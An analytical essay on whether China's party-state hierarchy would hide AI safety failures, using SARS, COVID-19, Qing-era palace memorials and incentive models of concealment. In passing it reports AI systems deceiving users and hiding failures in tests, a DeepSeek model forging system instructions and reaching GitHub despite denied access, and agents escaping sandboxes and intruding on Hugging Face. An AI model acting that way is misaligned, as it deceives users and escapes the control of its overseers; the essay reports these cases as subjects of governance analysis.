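# Do Party-State Hierarchies Hide AI Safety Failures? Incentives to Conceal Bad News in China and the State's Power to Compel Disclosure

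## What does it mean to surface an AI safety failure in China, and who reports to whom?

China is a party-state, in which a single party, the Chinese Communist Party, controls government appointments at every level. Officials owe their posts to their superiors, and on several occasions they have hidden bad news from them. Local authorities hid the SARS outbreak in 2003, delayed news of COVID-19 in Wuhan at the turn of 2020, and have often falsified economic statistics. Chinese companies now build some of the world's most capable AI models, and some of these models have shown alarming behavior, meaning behavior that suggests a system may act dangerously against its developers' intentions. In the autumn of 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had deceived users and concealed failures in tests, according to The Indian Express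 article *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

Leaders who punish bad outcomes may never hear of them, because the person who sees a failure first is often the person who will be blamed for it. Yet the same leaders can act fast once they know. *Centralization vs. Decentralization in COVID-19 Responses* (Lv, Luo and Duckett, 2021) describes both happening within a few weeks. Wuhan's government kept news of cases from reaching Beijing; then, from about January 20, 2020, the central government (the top Party and state leadership, with the ministries under it) mobilized the country and contained the outbreak. Whether an AI failure would follow the same course depends largely on surfacing, which means getting knowledge of the failure from those who first see it to someone with the power and the will to act on it. A failure has not surfaced if an engineer's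 memo goes no further than a manager's inbox, or if a report goes to a city official who would rather not read it.

### Two superiors and a scorecard

China has five levels of government, from the nation down through provinces, prefectures and counties to townships. At each level, a Party committee leads the government, and the committee's secretary outranks the governor or mayor. The Party also chooses governors, mayors and their deputies.

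Local officials have two sets of superiors. The staff of a city health commission, for example, answer to the city's Party secretary and mayor, who are their horizontal leaders, and to provincial health officials, who are their vertical leaders. Lv and colleagues stress that horizontal leaders have far more power, because they issue binding orders and decide careers, while vertical leaders send only non-binding professional instructions. When the two conflict, local officials normally follow their horizontal leaders.

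Beijing tolerates this because it needs local initiative. Since the 1980s local officials have had wide powers over economic policy, and many scholars credit those powers with much of the country's growth. As a result, local governments often depart from the center's policies even though the center holds nearly all formal authority. In China Leadership Monitor's *Interview with Xueguang Zhou*, the sociologist traces this paradox to basic tensions in how China governs itself.

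The cadre evaluation system (a cadre is a Party or government official) scores local leaders on weighted tasks, and the scores affect who gets promoted. The Diplomat's *Changing Cadre Incentives* (2024) distinguishes hard targets, which are binding and measurable, from soft targets, which are neither. GDP growth has been the most important hard target, and in many cases a veto target, meaning a leader who misses it loses credit for everything else. Lv and colleagues rank social stability even higher, since a street protest can end a career, especially during an important political event. When money and attention are short, leaders give less priority to goals that are hard to measure, such as environmental protection.

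AI model safety looks like a goal of that sort. Growth of the AI industry, by contrast, has numerical targets. Liaoning province, for example, wants an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027, according to a 2025 history of Chinese AI policy from the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute.

How much the scorecard determines officials' careers is disputed. *Meritocracy or Patronage*, a study of provincial-level officials between 1978 and 2020, finds that economic performance did not raise their chances of promotion, while work ties with central leaders did. If that is right, officials near the top have more reason to protect a patron's goodwill than a growth figure, which also gives them a reason to hide embarrassing failures. The finding does not extend to mayors and county heads. The targets are also changing. *China shifts cadre-appraisal metrics away from pure GDP growth,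 resetting mindsets* (Chen 2026) describes a five-month campaign to put social welfare and long-term sustainability ahead of expansion and to curb debt, fraud and vanity projects, though five months may not be enough to change habits formed over decades.

### The path of a warning

Most of the leading Chinese developers are private firms, meaning the state does not run them. A review by SemiAnalysis, a Californian research company, covered nine developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. DeepSeek is a startup tied to a hedge fund, High-Flyer. There are also government-backed institutes, such as the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which build or study models, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which works under the city's government. An institute's director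 already answers to officials, so a warning raised there starts close to the state hierarchy, whereas a warning raised in a private firm reaches it only if managers pass it on.

Private companies in China can still have close ties to the state. A fund overseen by the internet regulator takes "golden shares", small stakes that carry special rights, in major digital companies, according to The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023). The Carnegie Endowment cites reports that authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, screen investors before they meet the company's leaders and have told headhunters not to approach its staff.

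Suppose an engineer at such a firm sees a model do something alarming in a test. Telling a manager may delay a launch that colleagues have worked on for months, and the engineer risks being seen as a troublemaker. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese laboratories have no whistleblower policy. Colville also lists many problems that engineers evidently did report, since their companies published them in technical papers. Familiar technical problems therefore seem to reach managers. Reporting outside the company is riskier. Some DeepSeek employees have reportedly surrendered their passports because they know things that could count as state secrets.

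The managers could lose the product, and possibly the company. Their report would go to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of public-facing AI services, usually through its provincial office. Chinese technology executives know what the CAC did to DiDi, the ride-hailing company. In July 2021, two days after DiDi raised $4.4 billion on the New York stock exchange, the CAC opened a review and stopped the company from registering new users. It then ordered Chinese app stores to remove DiDi's apps. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) reports that DiDi had lost half its market value by the time the CAC fined it $1.2 billion, more than a year after the review began. The agency withheld the full decision on national security grounds.

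DiDi's case is weak evidence that candor is dangerous, because its trouble did not begin with the company admitting a failure. It may have angered the CAC by listing its shares after the regulator had asked for a delay. The case does show executives how much a single regulator can take away, for reasons that other firms cannot discern. The rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, encourage firms to report. According to China Law Library's translation, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, a firm that reports and responds properly may escape some or all of the penalty, while one whose late or false report causes significant harm faces a heavier one. An executive who thinks that nobody else will find out may still prefer silence.

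The CAC has branches from the province down to the county, and each answers to both the CAC office above it and the local Party committee. *How Do Toothless Tigers Bite?* (Zhang, Xu and Liu 2024) draws on three months spent in 2022 at one district office in a prosperous eastern city, and on interviews with 42 current and former staff. The office had seven formal employees. The CAC office above it gave occasional professional guidance, while the Party committee controlled its staffing, budget, promotions and punishments. Superiors expected hourly reports on unwelcome online posts. The officers most feared that a superior would notice something they had missed, and they tried to settle each problem before a superior learned of it.

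An officer with that fear might report an AI failure at once to avoid being caught out, or might work with the company to keep it quiet. The choice probably depends on how likely the officer thinks superiors are to learn of the failure another way. The comparison is loose, since the district office worked on censorship and a provincial office has a higher rank and more resources. But the Party committee has the same hold over careers, and in a province that counts on its AI champion, the committee also has a growth figure to defend.

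Some reports may also lawfully stop at the province. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come Into Effect* (2025), explains that companies must report incidents classed as "relatively major" or above, but the provincial office is only required to forward "major" and "particularly major" ones to the national CAC. (China Law Library's translation omits the second threshold.) Whether a report reaches the national CAC can therefore depend on how the incident is classified on the first day, when people know least about it.

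The national CAC is close to the top leadership. It is both a state regulator and a Party office, and it serves as the executive arm of a commission that Xi Jinping chairs, according to Lingua Sinica's *Cyberspace Administration of China*. Its officials have their own record to protect, because AI companies must file public-facing services with them (238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023), and a dangerous model that had passed their checks would reflect badly on them. But they might also gain from bad news. Because the CAC's job is control, a scare about runaway AI would favor it over the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. The Carnegie Endowment describes a contest between the two over AI policy, in which even the order of signatures on a regulation affects budgets and careers.

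Reports of software vulnerabilities go instead to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which also promotes the industry that such reports would embarrass.

In public, China's senior leaders sound receptive to warnings about AI. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters text in Prothom Alo. On September 1 a senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, asked for particular vigilance over models that bypass their test environments and attack outside systems, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. These leaders would presumably want to know about safety failures. They could lose national prestige and momentum in their drive to spread AI through the whole economy, but this affects how they respond to a warning and whom they tell, and gives them little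 reason to avoid hearing it. Warnings are more likely to be held back at lower levels.

Information could also travel through a parallel channel that bypasses the people who would take the blame. The 2025 rules provide for a telephone hotline and encourage individuals to report major incidents, though an engineer whose employer has no whistleblower policy would need some courage to call. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, as a network of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. The association does not appear to have the structure to test frontier models itself, but its well-connected members, including a former vice minister of foreign affairs, could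 pass warnings upward once others had found a problem.

### Telling Beijing and telling the public

A failure can surface inside the state without becoming public. The 2025 rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to anyone else. Colville points out that the United States has no comprehensive federal rule guaranteeing public disclosure either. In July 2026, however, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, the public heard about it from Hugging Face before OpenAI published its own account. In China both the developer and the victim would have a channel for reporting to the authorities, and Colville thinks either would be less likely to tell the public than in the United States.

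Z.ai's handling of software vulnerabilities shows how disclosure to the state can differ from disclosure to the public. The company published a list of vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had identified, and said it included only those already public. It later removed the list and said that future findings would appear through state databases. After that, the authorities knew as much as before, or more, while outsiders depended on what the state chose to release.

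Silence in the press is therefore poor evidence that Beijing does not know. Testing whether the hierarchy hides failures from its own leaders requires evidence of internal reporting, which is scarce, and some unpublished failures may have been reported internally. But public complaints are also one way the center learns what local officials leave out of their reports, and Zhang and colleagues note that higher-level cyberspace offices may tolerate some criticism of local governments for the information it provides. Suppressing such criticism makes the center more dependent on official reports.

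### Three kinds of failure

How hard a failure is to hide depends on who can see it. At first, only the developer's own staff can see an alarming result in internal testing (kind a). For example, DeepSeek has published that one of its models tried to forge official system instructions, brought down internal systems, and reached the code-sharing site GitHub although its developers had denied it access by other channels. Nobody outside the company would have known if it had left this out of its paper. For such a result, every step of the reporting path matters, beginning with the engineer.

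When a deployed system harms outsiders (kind b), the victims have their own reasons to speak, and they hire investigators. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, a November 2026 Bloomberg report by Ding and Anderson, mentions findings by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organizations in 14 countries. Human attackers directed that harm, so it is weak evidence of whether the model would misbehave by itself, but it shows an outside firm tracing damage to a Chinese model without the developer's help. A case can also change from one kind to another, as when the Hugging Face intrusion began in a test, where only OpenAI could have seen it, and ended up harming a third party.

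A flaw in released open weights (kind c) is the hardest to hide. Weights are the internal settings of a trained model, and once a developer publishes them, anyone with enough computing power can run the model and reproduce the flaw. In August 2026, Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) at the British government's AI Security Institute, and no Chinese official could have kept that result from the British. Outside checks can also help a developer. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports follow-up research suggesting that when Alibaba's Qwen models contacted the company's servers without permission, the cause was probably an accident.

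Developers decide how much of their work stays open to such checks. Alibaba released the latest model in its flagship Qwen series without the weights, after the government had proposed an export ban on AI tools with dangerous offensive abilities. Alibaba's own engineers are now likely to be the first to see flaws in the model that any outsider could once have found.

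## Why do people in a hierarchy hold back bad news?

An official who learns of a problem may suffer a loss whether he reports it or conceals it. Let r be his loss from reporting it, such as missing a target or losing a superior's goodwill. Let P be his loss if he conceals the problem and it comes out anyway, and let q be the probability that it does. His average loss from concealment is then qP, so he reports only if r is less than qP, which means q must be higher than r/P.

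With r = 2 and P = 10, the official conceals a failure whenever q is below 0.2. If the government doubles both penalties after a scandal, to 4 for a reported failure and 20 for a hidden one, the threshold is still 0.2 and his behavior does not change. Halving r or doubling P alone lowers the threshold to 0.1. A government that wants to hear about problems therefore has to punish hiding a failure much more harshly than reporting one, or make discovery more likely. Harsher punishment across the board does not help, but it is a common response to a scandal because superiors who are angry about a failure tend to punish everyone connected with it.

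The model assumes that the official can estimate q and weighs losses in proportion to their size, which real officials may not do. An official who is especially afraid of ruin may report at a lower q, while one who expects to change posts next year may count only the chance of discovery before he leaves.

### Loss on the way up

Someone makes this calculation at every level a report passes through. If each of five levels passes on 80% of the bad news it receives, only about 33% (0.8⁵) reaches the top, even though nobody in the chain is especially dishonest.

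Raising every level from 0.8 to 0.9 would bring the share of reports that arrive up to 59%. Adding an independent parallel channel that works only half the time would bring it to about 66%, because the channel would pick up half of the 67% of reports that the chain loses. But if the city leaders who hold up reports in the chain can also block the channel, the two will fail together and the share may stay near 33%.

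A parallel channel also changes how people in the chain behave. If an official knows that his superiors have an even chance of hearing the news from someone else, q is at least 0.5. With r = 2 and P = 10, his expected penalty for concealment is at least 5, which is more than r, so he reports. If officials at every level reason this way, all the news goes up through the ordinary chain and the parallel channel carries almost nothing new. The number of reports that arrive through a channel is therefore a poor measure of whether it works.

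Bad news can also weaken as it moves up a hierarchy. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast 1993) showed that subordinates have a reason to agree with their boss whenever she judges their work by her own opinion. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives a simple version. An employee works to estimate an unknown number, and his boss has a rougher estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true number, she can only reward him for coming close to her estimate, so he will shade his answer toward what he thinks she believes. This can happen even if she sincerely wants the truth and nobody has threatened anyone. If the people at the top expect zero risk and each of five levels reports half the figure it received, a 40% risk reaches the top as about 1%.

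Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, add that firms often use bureaucratic rules to hand out rewards, partly because checking supervisors' judgments directly can itself create yes men. The numerical targets in China's cadre evaluation system can be seen as such rules, because they leave less to a superior's personal preferences. But they also give local officials numbers to falsify, as later evidence on economic statistics shows.

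### Choosing not to look

So far the official already knows about the problem. He may be able to arrange things so that he never finds out.

Suppose a company loses r = 2 if it reports a fault and P = 10 if it conceals one that later comes out, which happens with probability q = 0.3. It will report any fault it finds, because concealment would lose it 3 on average. But suppose it loses only 4 if a fault it never looked for comes out, since nobody can accuse it of hiding what it did not know. Its expected loss from not looking is then 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, which is less than the 2 it would lose by finding and reporting the fault, so it prefers not to look. Raising P makes no difference, because the company would already report any fault it found. The regulator has to raise the penalty for failing to test, reduce the loss from reporting, or have somebody else do the testing.

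An AI developer is in this position if it must report alarming model behavior it finds and is then penalized for having produced it. The numbers don't include one strong reason to test, which is that developers can fix a fault before it drives customers away. They will therefore keep looking for faults that annoy users, but they may look less hard for rare faults that would mostly hurt other people or that they would not know how to fix. A regulator would also find this hard to notice because, unlike a suppressed test result, a test that nobody ran leaves no files or witnesses.

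### Paying for a warning

The obvious remedy is to reward people who bring bad news. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, worked out what the reward should be and why it is expensive. In their model, a boss hires an agent to run a project but cannot see how hard the agent works. Partway through, the agent alone learns how likely the project is to succeed. He reports a probability to the boss, who then cancels the project or lets it continue. The best contract pays the agent most if the project succeeds, least if it fails without warning, and something in between if his warning leads the boss to cancel it.

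If success pays a bonus of 10 and failure pays nothing extra, a boss who wants a warning whenever the chance of success is below 30% must pay 3 for it. An agent who sees a 20% chance of success expects 2 if he keeps quiet, so he speaks up, while one who sees a 50% chance expects 5 and carries on.

But a lazy agent can collect the 3 as well. If the boss cancels a project, she never learns whether it would have succeeded, which was her only evidence of how hard the agent had worked. She therefore has to offer a bigger bonus for success to keep him working. Levitt and Snyder find that she does better if she promises in advance to let some projects run even though she expects to lose money on them. If she cannot make that promise binding, warnings may reduce effort so much that she prefers not to ask for them. When she can use a warning without touching the project, for instance by licensing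 a rival technology as a fallback, she still sees the outcome and pays nothing extra for honesty.

Beijing is badly placed to make such a promise because it can step in almost anywhere, as it did with COVID-19. A local official who gives early warning of an outbreak may lose control of the response to his superiors and never get the chance to show that his own measures would have worked.

Levitt and Snyder had no systematic data, so they support the theory with examples. Many honor codes promise lighter punishment to people who come forward, and courts usually do the same for a guilty plea. The leniency in China's 2025 rules on cybersecurity incidents lowers r in the same way. Independent auditors can report bad news freely because they did not cause it. But an auditor who later realizes that he missed a fraud has his own mistake to hide, as does a regulator that has cleared a dangerous model.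 Levitt and Snyder also mention police departments, where officers seldom pass bad news up because they deal only with their direct superiors and punishments are severe. They suspect that police chiefs may not gain much from hearing it.

### Secret letters to the emperor

In Levitt and Snyder's model, only one person holds the news. Usually several people do, and each has to guess whether the others will keep quiet. China's Qing dynasty, which ended in 1912, left unusual evidence on this because its emperors ran a confidential channel for reports and kept the letters. The National Palace Museum in Taipei traces these "palace memorials" to the Kangxi Emperor, who died in 1722, and says his successor Yongzheng developed the system further. According to the working paper *Coalitions, Retaliation, and Whistleblowing* (Miao, Noe and Yan, 2024), each letter traveled in a locked box, and only the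 writer and the emperor had keys. Ordinary memorials passed through several offices on the way, so the emperor's rivals could read them first.

The channel's weakness was that most of the people who used it would share the blame for a badly handled flood or famine. A province had at most three top officials (a governor-general, a governor and an administration commissioner), and they sent more than 80% of the memorials about disasters. Lower officials who were entitled to write seldom reported anything important because they feared their superiors. One of them, Li Yuchang, discovered that officials had concealed a disaster and embezzled money, and local authorities murdered him before he could report it.

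Miao and colleagues model two officials who both know of a disaster. In round numbers that match the paper's own example, each official gets 10 if neither reports it and the emperor never finds out, and 5 if both report. An official who reports while his partner stays silent gets 7, and an official the emperor catches hiding the disaster gets nothing. If one official stays silent, the other does better by staying silent too, as long as the chance of discovery is below 30%. This is the rule from the start of the section, with r = 3 and P = 10.

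Officials who report bad news can lose their colleagues' cooperation. In the full model, the two officials work together for two periods and then move on to new partners. An official who reports in the first period loses his partner's cooperation in the second, and if his name leaks, his later partners will not cover for him either. When 15% of names leak, the officials can sustain a cover-up if the chance of discovery is no higher than 46% in the first period and 39% in the second. When half of them leak, the limits rise to 50% and 45%. Honesty can also sustain itself, since an official who expects his partner to report gains nothing by staying silent. Whether a pair reports or conceals depends on how much they trust each other to hide things.

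To test this, the researchers compared memorials from 1723 to 1909 with local histories, which independent scholars usually wrote. The histories record 6,898 disasters, and the researchers found no report to the emperor for 3,775 of them (54.7%). Elsewhere the paper puts the hidden share at about 46% and does not explain the difference. Either figure may overstate concealment, because the researchers counted every missing report as a cover-up, though some officials may have used the ordinary memorials instead and some letters may not have survived. Miao and colleagues also checked whether the top officials simply didn't know what happened in remote counties. Distance from the provincial capital made no difference to reporting, which suggests that they usually knew.

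In slides for a later talk under the same title, Miao, Noe and Yan (2025) give estimates of how much various circumstances changed the chance that officials hid a disaster:

| Circumstance | Change in the chance of concealment, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Province at the far end of the road network | +28 |
| A confidant of the emperor among the top officials | +27 |
| Only two top officials in the province | +12 |
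| Each extra year until the next evaluation | +2.5 |
| Anti-corruption campaign under way | −9 |
| Disaster struck several provinces | −18 |
| Censors active in the region | −20 |

Several of the largest effects concern outsiders. Censors were inspectors who toured several provinces and reported directly to the emperor. Fewer officials from elsewhere passed through a province at the end of the road, and when a flood crossed a border, the neighboring governor could report it. All of these change q. More surprisingly, the emperor's confidants concealed more, though he might expect the truth from men he trusted. Miao and colleagues explain that a confidant could retaliate more easily and expected forgiveness if the emperor found out.

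These are correlations, and emperors chose where to send their censors and favorites, so a confidant may have gone to a province because it was already in trouble. Some of the evidence on retaliation is also weaker than the paper suggests. The paper cites mixed teams of Manchu and Han Chinese officials as a case in which fear of better-connected colleagues kept people quiet, but the estimate is 1.3 points with a larger margin of error, so the true effect could be zero.

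Famine was about 3 percentage points more likely where officials had hidden a disaster. The paper also reports that concealment made uprisings 6% more likely, while the later slides show a rise of 0.6 percentage points.

Officials can sometimes profit from reporting bad news, too. In the 1780s, the Qing court found that the governor of Gansu had reported droughts that never happened so that he and his fellow officials could steal the relief money. The CAC may have a milder version of this motive, because it could gain from a scare about AI.

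### Why a ruler may let journalists work

The more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him, so he cannot know how much support he really has. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). Fear raises r. If the ruler responds by also punishing concealment more harshly, he raises P, which may only offset the rise in r. Wintrobe's dictators therefore also win loyalty with favors. Egorov and Sonin note a drawback of choosing people for their loyalty in a survey of research on non-democracies: some of the posts that loyalists fill require competence. A loyal but less able official may fail to notice a problem at all.

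Journalists can help a ruler learn what officials hide. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009), argue that a ruler who needs a capable bureaucracy benefits from a press that exposes bad officials, because he can then reward and punish the right people. A ruler with oil income needs good officials less, so he loses less by silencing the press. In their data from many countries, the media are less free where there is more oil, especially in non-democracies. China's government depends on a productive economy, so on this theory it should want some honest reporting.

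It also has reason to fear such reporting, because people who learn that discontent is widespread may rise up together. *China's Strategic Censorship* (Lorentzen 2014) models a regime that manages both concerns by letting journalists investigate lower-level officials and adjusting how much they may publish to the level of social tension. China has done something like this. In 1994, its state broadcaster began *Focus*, a prime-time program that investigated official corruption. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts 2013) found a similar pattern online, where censors allowed much criticism of the government but removed posts that might bring people together in protest.

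For a county official, q therefore depends on how tense the political situation is. In calm years a reporter may expose him. That risk falls when tension rises and the center tightens control, and a serious outbreak or accident is the kind of event that raises tension. So the press may be least useful to Beijing when the news is worst. Provincial leaders also have no reason to share the center's tolerance of critical reporting, because the stories the center finds useful are about them and their subordinates.

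The press is a weak check on companies as well. *Censorship, the Media, and the Market in China* (2020) describes how state-owned enterprises and large private companies push the state to censor negative reports, or pay media companies to drop them. Reporters once had some freedom to cover the economy, but the authorities have since restricted economic journalism and even arrested people for reporting bad economic news.

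### Any large organization, and a party-state

Most of this would also be true of a large American company. Its managers weigh the consequences of reporting a problem against the chance of being found out, news gets lost between levels of management, and people tell the boss what she already thinks. Its lawyers may prefer that nobody run a certain test. Levitt and Snyder's examples come mainly from Western firms and institutions, including the British bank Barings, which collapsed after trading losses that an early warning might have limited. Officials in a democracy may also hide things from the mayor they answer to.

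A party-state differs mainly in having few parallel channels that the people in charge do not control. Elsewhere, a journalist, a court and an opposition party can each expose a hidden failure, and each may gain by doing so. If three such outsiders work independently and each has a 20% chance of exposing a given problem, q is 49%, far above the 20% threshold in the first example. A Chinese provincial leader has influence over the local newspapers and courts and faces no opposition party. If he can silence all the outsiders, q may fall close to zero, and then even a very large P will not make his subordinates talk.

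For companies in particular, lawsuits are one source of P. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, model a firm that investors can sue for hiding unfavorable information. They conclude that stricter law can be an efficient way to get firms to disclose information, especially proprietary information, though firms then volunteer less good news. A developer with few outside shareholders, Chinese or American, presumably faces less of this pressure.

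One-party rule probably raises r for officials as well, because someone who loses the Party's favor cannot run for another party or wait for a change of government.

A party-state may have one advantage, which is that its central government can send inspectors into a province without asking a court or a legislature, as the Qing emperors sent their censors. Inspectors can raise q without a free press if their careers depend on Beijing and the leaders they inspect have no power over them.

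## How was SARS hidden in 2003, and what brought it out?

SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) is a contagious lung disease that first appeared in Guangdong, a province in southern China, in November 2002. It killed fewer than 800 people worldwide. Officials hid its extent for more than three months. Then, within a few days in April 2003, the central government ordered them to report honestly and dismissed a minister and a mayor. The political scientist Yanzhong Huang describes the concealment and the reversal in a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004).

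### From the first patients to the State Council

At first, news of the disease traveled fairly well within the health system. Health staff in Guangdong noticed a strange illness by mid-December, and on January 2 a team of experts went to the city of Heyuan to investigate. A doctor in Guangzhou, the provincial capital, was treating a patient from Heyuan and quickly told the local disease-control station. Ministry of Health experts reached Guangzhou on January 20, from which Huang infers that the station had told the province and the province had told the ministry. The public, however, was misinformed. *Information Control and Self-Censorship in the PRC and the Spread of SARS* (2003), a study by the US government's Congressional-Executive Commission on China, reports that when Heyuan's residents rushed to buy medicine in early January, newspapers told them that the virus was a rumor and that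 a change in the weather had made people ill.

The experts' report went to the provincial health bureau on January 27. It was marked "top secret", so only the province's top health officials could open it, and none of them was available for three days. The bureau then sent a bulletin to hospitals, but most of their staff had left for the Chinese New Year holiday. The three-day delay probably mattered less than the report's failure to mention signs that the disease was highly contagious or to call for strict precautions. By the end of February, health workers made up nearly half of Guangzhou's 900 cases.

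The secrecy mark did more lasting harm because it barred Guangdong's health officials from discussing the outbreak with other provinces or with neighboring Hong Kong. The ministry informed provincial health bureaus and the World Health Organization (WHO) around February 7, but little of this information seems to have reached hospital wards. When a military hospital in Beijing admitted northern China's first SARS patient on March 2, his doctors knew almost nothing about the disease.

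Public alarm in Guangdong forced officials into a partial admission in February 2003. On February 8 people there began texting each other about a "deadly flu", and within days they had bought up the antibiotics in pharmacies and, in some cities, the vinegar in shops, because its fumes were supposed to disinfect the air. On February 11 provincial officials admitted to 305 cases at a press conference, and Guangzhou's government announced that the illness was "comprehensively" under control. Newspapers could then cover the disease until February 23, when the provincial propaganda bureau stopped the coverage after some of them questioned how the government had handled it. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, was about to meet to install a new government.

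The epidemic was raging in Beijing from about March 1. The city's leaders feared that news of it would disturb the National People's Congress, so they hid its extent from the Party leadership and the public. On April 2 the new premier, Wen Jiabao, chaired a meeting of the State Council, China's cabinet, on SARS. After a briefing from the Ministry of Health, the meeting declared the disease "already" under "effective control". It also put the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, in charge of prevention, according to Joseph Fewsmith's *China's Response to SARS*. The next day Zhang told reporters that Beijing had seen 12 cases and three deaths, although one military hospital in the city was treating 60 patients.

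Guangdong and Beijing failed in different ways. Guangdong's officials kept the disease from the public, but the ministry knew about it in January, and Huang thinks it safe to assume that the minister told the vice premier in charge of health. The top leaders gave no explicit order until April 2, probably because they were busy preparing for the Congress. Beijing's city government withheld the news from those leaders. Only the Beijing episode clearly fits the theory that bad news gets lost on its way up, because the news from Guangdong mostly reached the central government, which did too little about it.

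### Why so many people kept quiet

Huang puts much of the blame on career incentives, because officials at all levels distort their reports for fear that they will lose a promotion over any mishap. He doesn't think this is unique to China, but he expects citizens' groups in a democracy to catch more of it. Guangdong's leaders also seem to have weighed the effect of the news on the local economy. The evidence about motives is circumstantial, resting on the timing of decisions and on what reporters learned from insiders.

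Beijing's city leaders apparently also believed they could handle the outbreak themselves, and they refused the ministry's help. An official who expects an outbreak to die out before anyone notices it will put the probability of detection close to zero. The journalist Philip Cunningham similarly argues in Nieman Reports that even those who suppressed the news could hardly have known how badly the gamble would turn out.

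Secrecy law explains doctors' silence better than career worries do, since most doctors had no political office to lose. ChinaFile's *How the Chinese Spread SARS* describes a rule that the health ministry and the state secrets bureau issued on January 23, 1996. It made "highest level infectious diseases" secret from the first case until the official announcement. Huang reads the rule as covering any infectious disease. Until the ministry announced an epidemic, a doctor or journalist who mentioned it risked prosecution for leaking state secrets.

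The US Congressional Research Service noted in *SARS, Avian Flu, and Other Challenges for China's Political, Social, and Economic Transformation* (2004) that the rule's text did not appear to be available, so few people could have checked how far it went. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China argues that such vagueness is enough to silence people. It cites Wan Yanhai, whom the authorities detained for almost a month in 2002 after he disclosed a government report on the spread of AIDS through contaminated blood. They released him once he had signed a confession.

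The 1989 law on infectious diseases gave officials another excuse. Provinces had to publicize an epidemic only after the ministry authorized them. The law listed the diseases that officials had to report, and atypical pneumonia, as doctors first called SARS, was not among them. The law allowed additions to the list but did not explain how to make them. Fewsmith points out that the same law already banned concealing dangerous outbreaks, but the ban did not prevent it. The ministry added SARS only in mid-April, so until then a local official could say that he had broken no reporting duty.

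The health ministry would have had trouble getting the facts even if it had wanted them. Health bureaus answered first to their provincial and city governments, so the ministry's guidance took effect only if local leaders cooperated. In *Dangerous Secrets* (2003), the record of a discussion before the same American commission, Huang adds that units of equal rank cannot give each other binding orders. One senior health official admitted that the ministry had to negotiate with other departments before it could do anything. Bureaucratic rivalry also slowed research. Only the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) could legally hold virus samples, so researchers from other institutions made many trips to Guangdong without getting any. The CDC itself had to bargain with local centers.

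The ministry had even less power over the army, which ran 16 of Beijing's 175 hospitals and had admitted many of the city's SARS patients but withheld their numbers from the ministry until mid-April. Some of the false information that reached the State Council on April 2 may therefore have resulted from the ministry's ignorance, but not all of it could have. The ministry reportedly knew what was happening in the capital, and in early March its officials had told hospital leaders that SARS was in Beijing and forbidden them to publicize it.

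Some of the delay had nothing to do with concealment. On February 18, after examining just two samples, the Chinese CDC's chief virologist announced that chlamydia bacteria caused the disease. WHO experts suspected bird flu at the end of February and recognized a new disease only in early March. Canada, a rich democracy, also struggled to control SARS. Even if every Chinese official had been candid in January, the outbreak might still have been serious, though doctors in Beijing and Hong Kong would have known what to look for.

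### Text messages, foreigners and a surgeon

Rumor spread some of the news that the press could not report. Huang cites a finding that 40.9% of urban residents had heard about the disease through unofficial means. The February text messages forced Guangdong to hold its press conference, but the officials who spoke there still decided which figures to give.

The virus then spread to places where Chinese officials did not control the news. Travelers fell ill in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Singapore and Canada, and investigators traced their infections to China. Hong Kong had a free press, and its reports reached the mainland through the internet and satellite television. In mid-March the WHO issued global warnings. The Los Angeles Times' *Fearing Panic, China Remains Quiet About Mystery Illness* reported that the WHO's representative in China, Henk Bekedam, had heard of cases in Beijing, while the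 health ministry said it had no information. The ministry had invited WHO experts to China, but they waited eight days to enter Guangdong. On April 2, the day of the State Council meeting, the WHO advised people not to visit Hong Kong or Guangdong. Huang calls this the first travel advisory in the WHO's 55-year history.

Jiang Yanyong, a 71-year-old Party member and retired surgeon at the army's elite No. 301 hospital, watched the minister's press conference on April 3. He telephoned colleagues at other military hospitals, who were as angry as he was. He then sent a statement to two television stations, but neither used it. The American magazine TIME (2003) published his account on its website on April 8 (Huang gives April 9). Jiang wrote that the No. 309 hospital alone had admitted 60 SARS patients, seven of whom had died. He also wrote that ten doctors and nurses at another hospital had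 caught the disease from one elderly man, and that officials had ordered silence during the Congress. His count for several hospitals was 106, according to PBS NewsHour's *China Accused of Concealing Extent of SARS Spread* (2003), or at least 120, according to Fewsmith.

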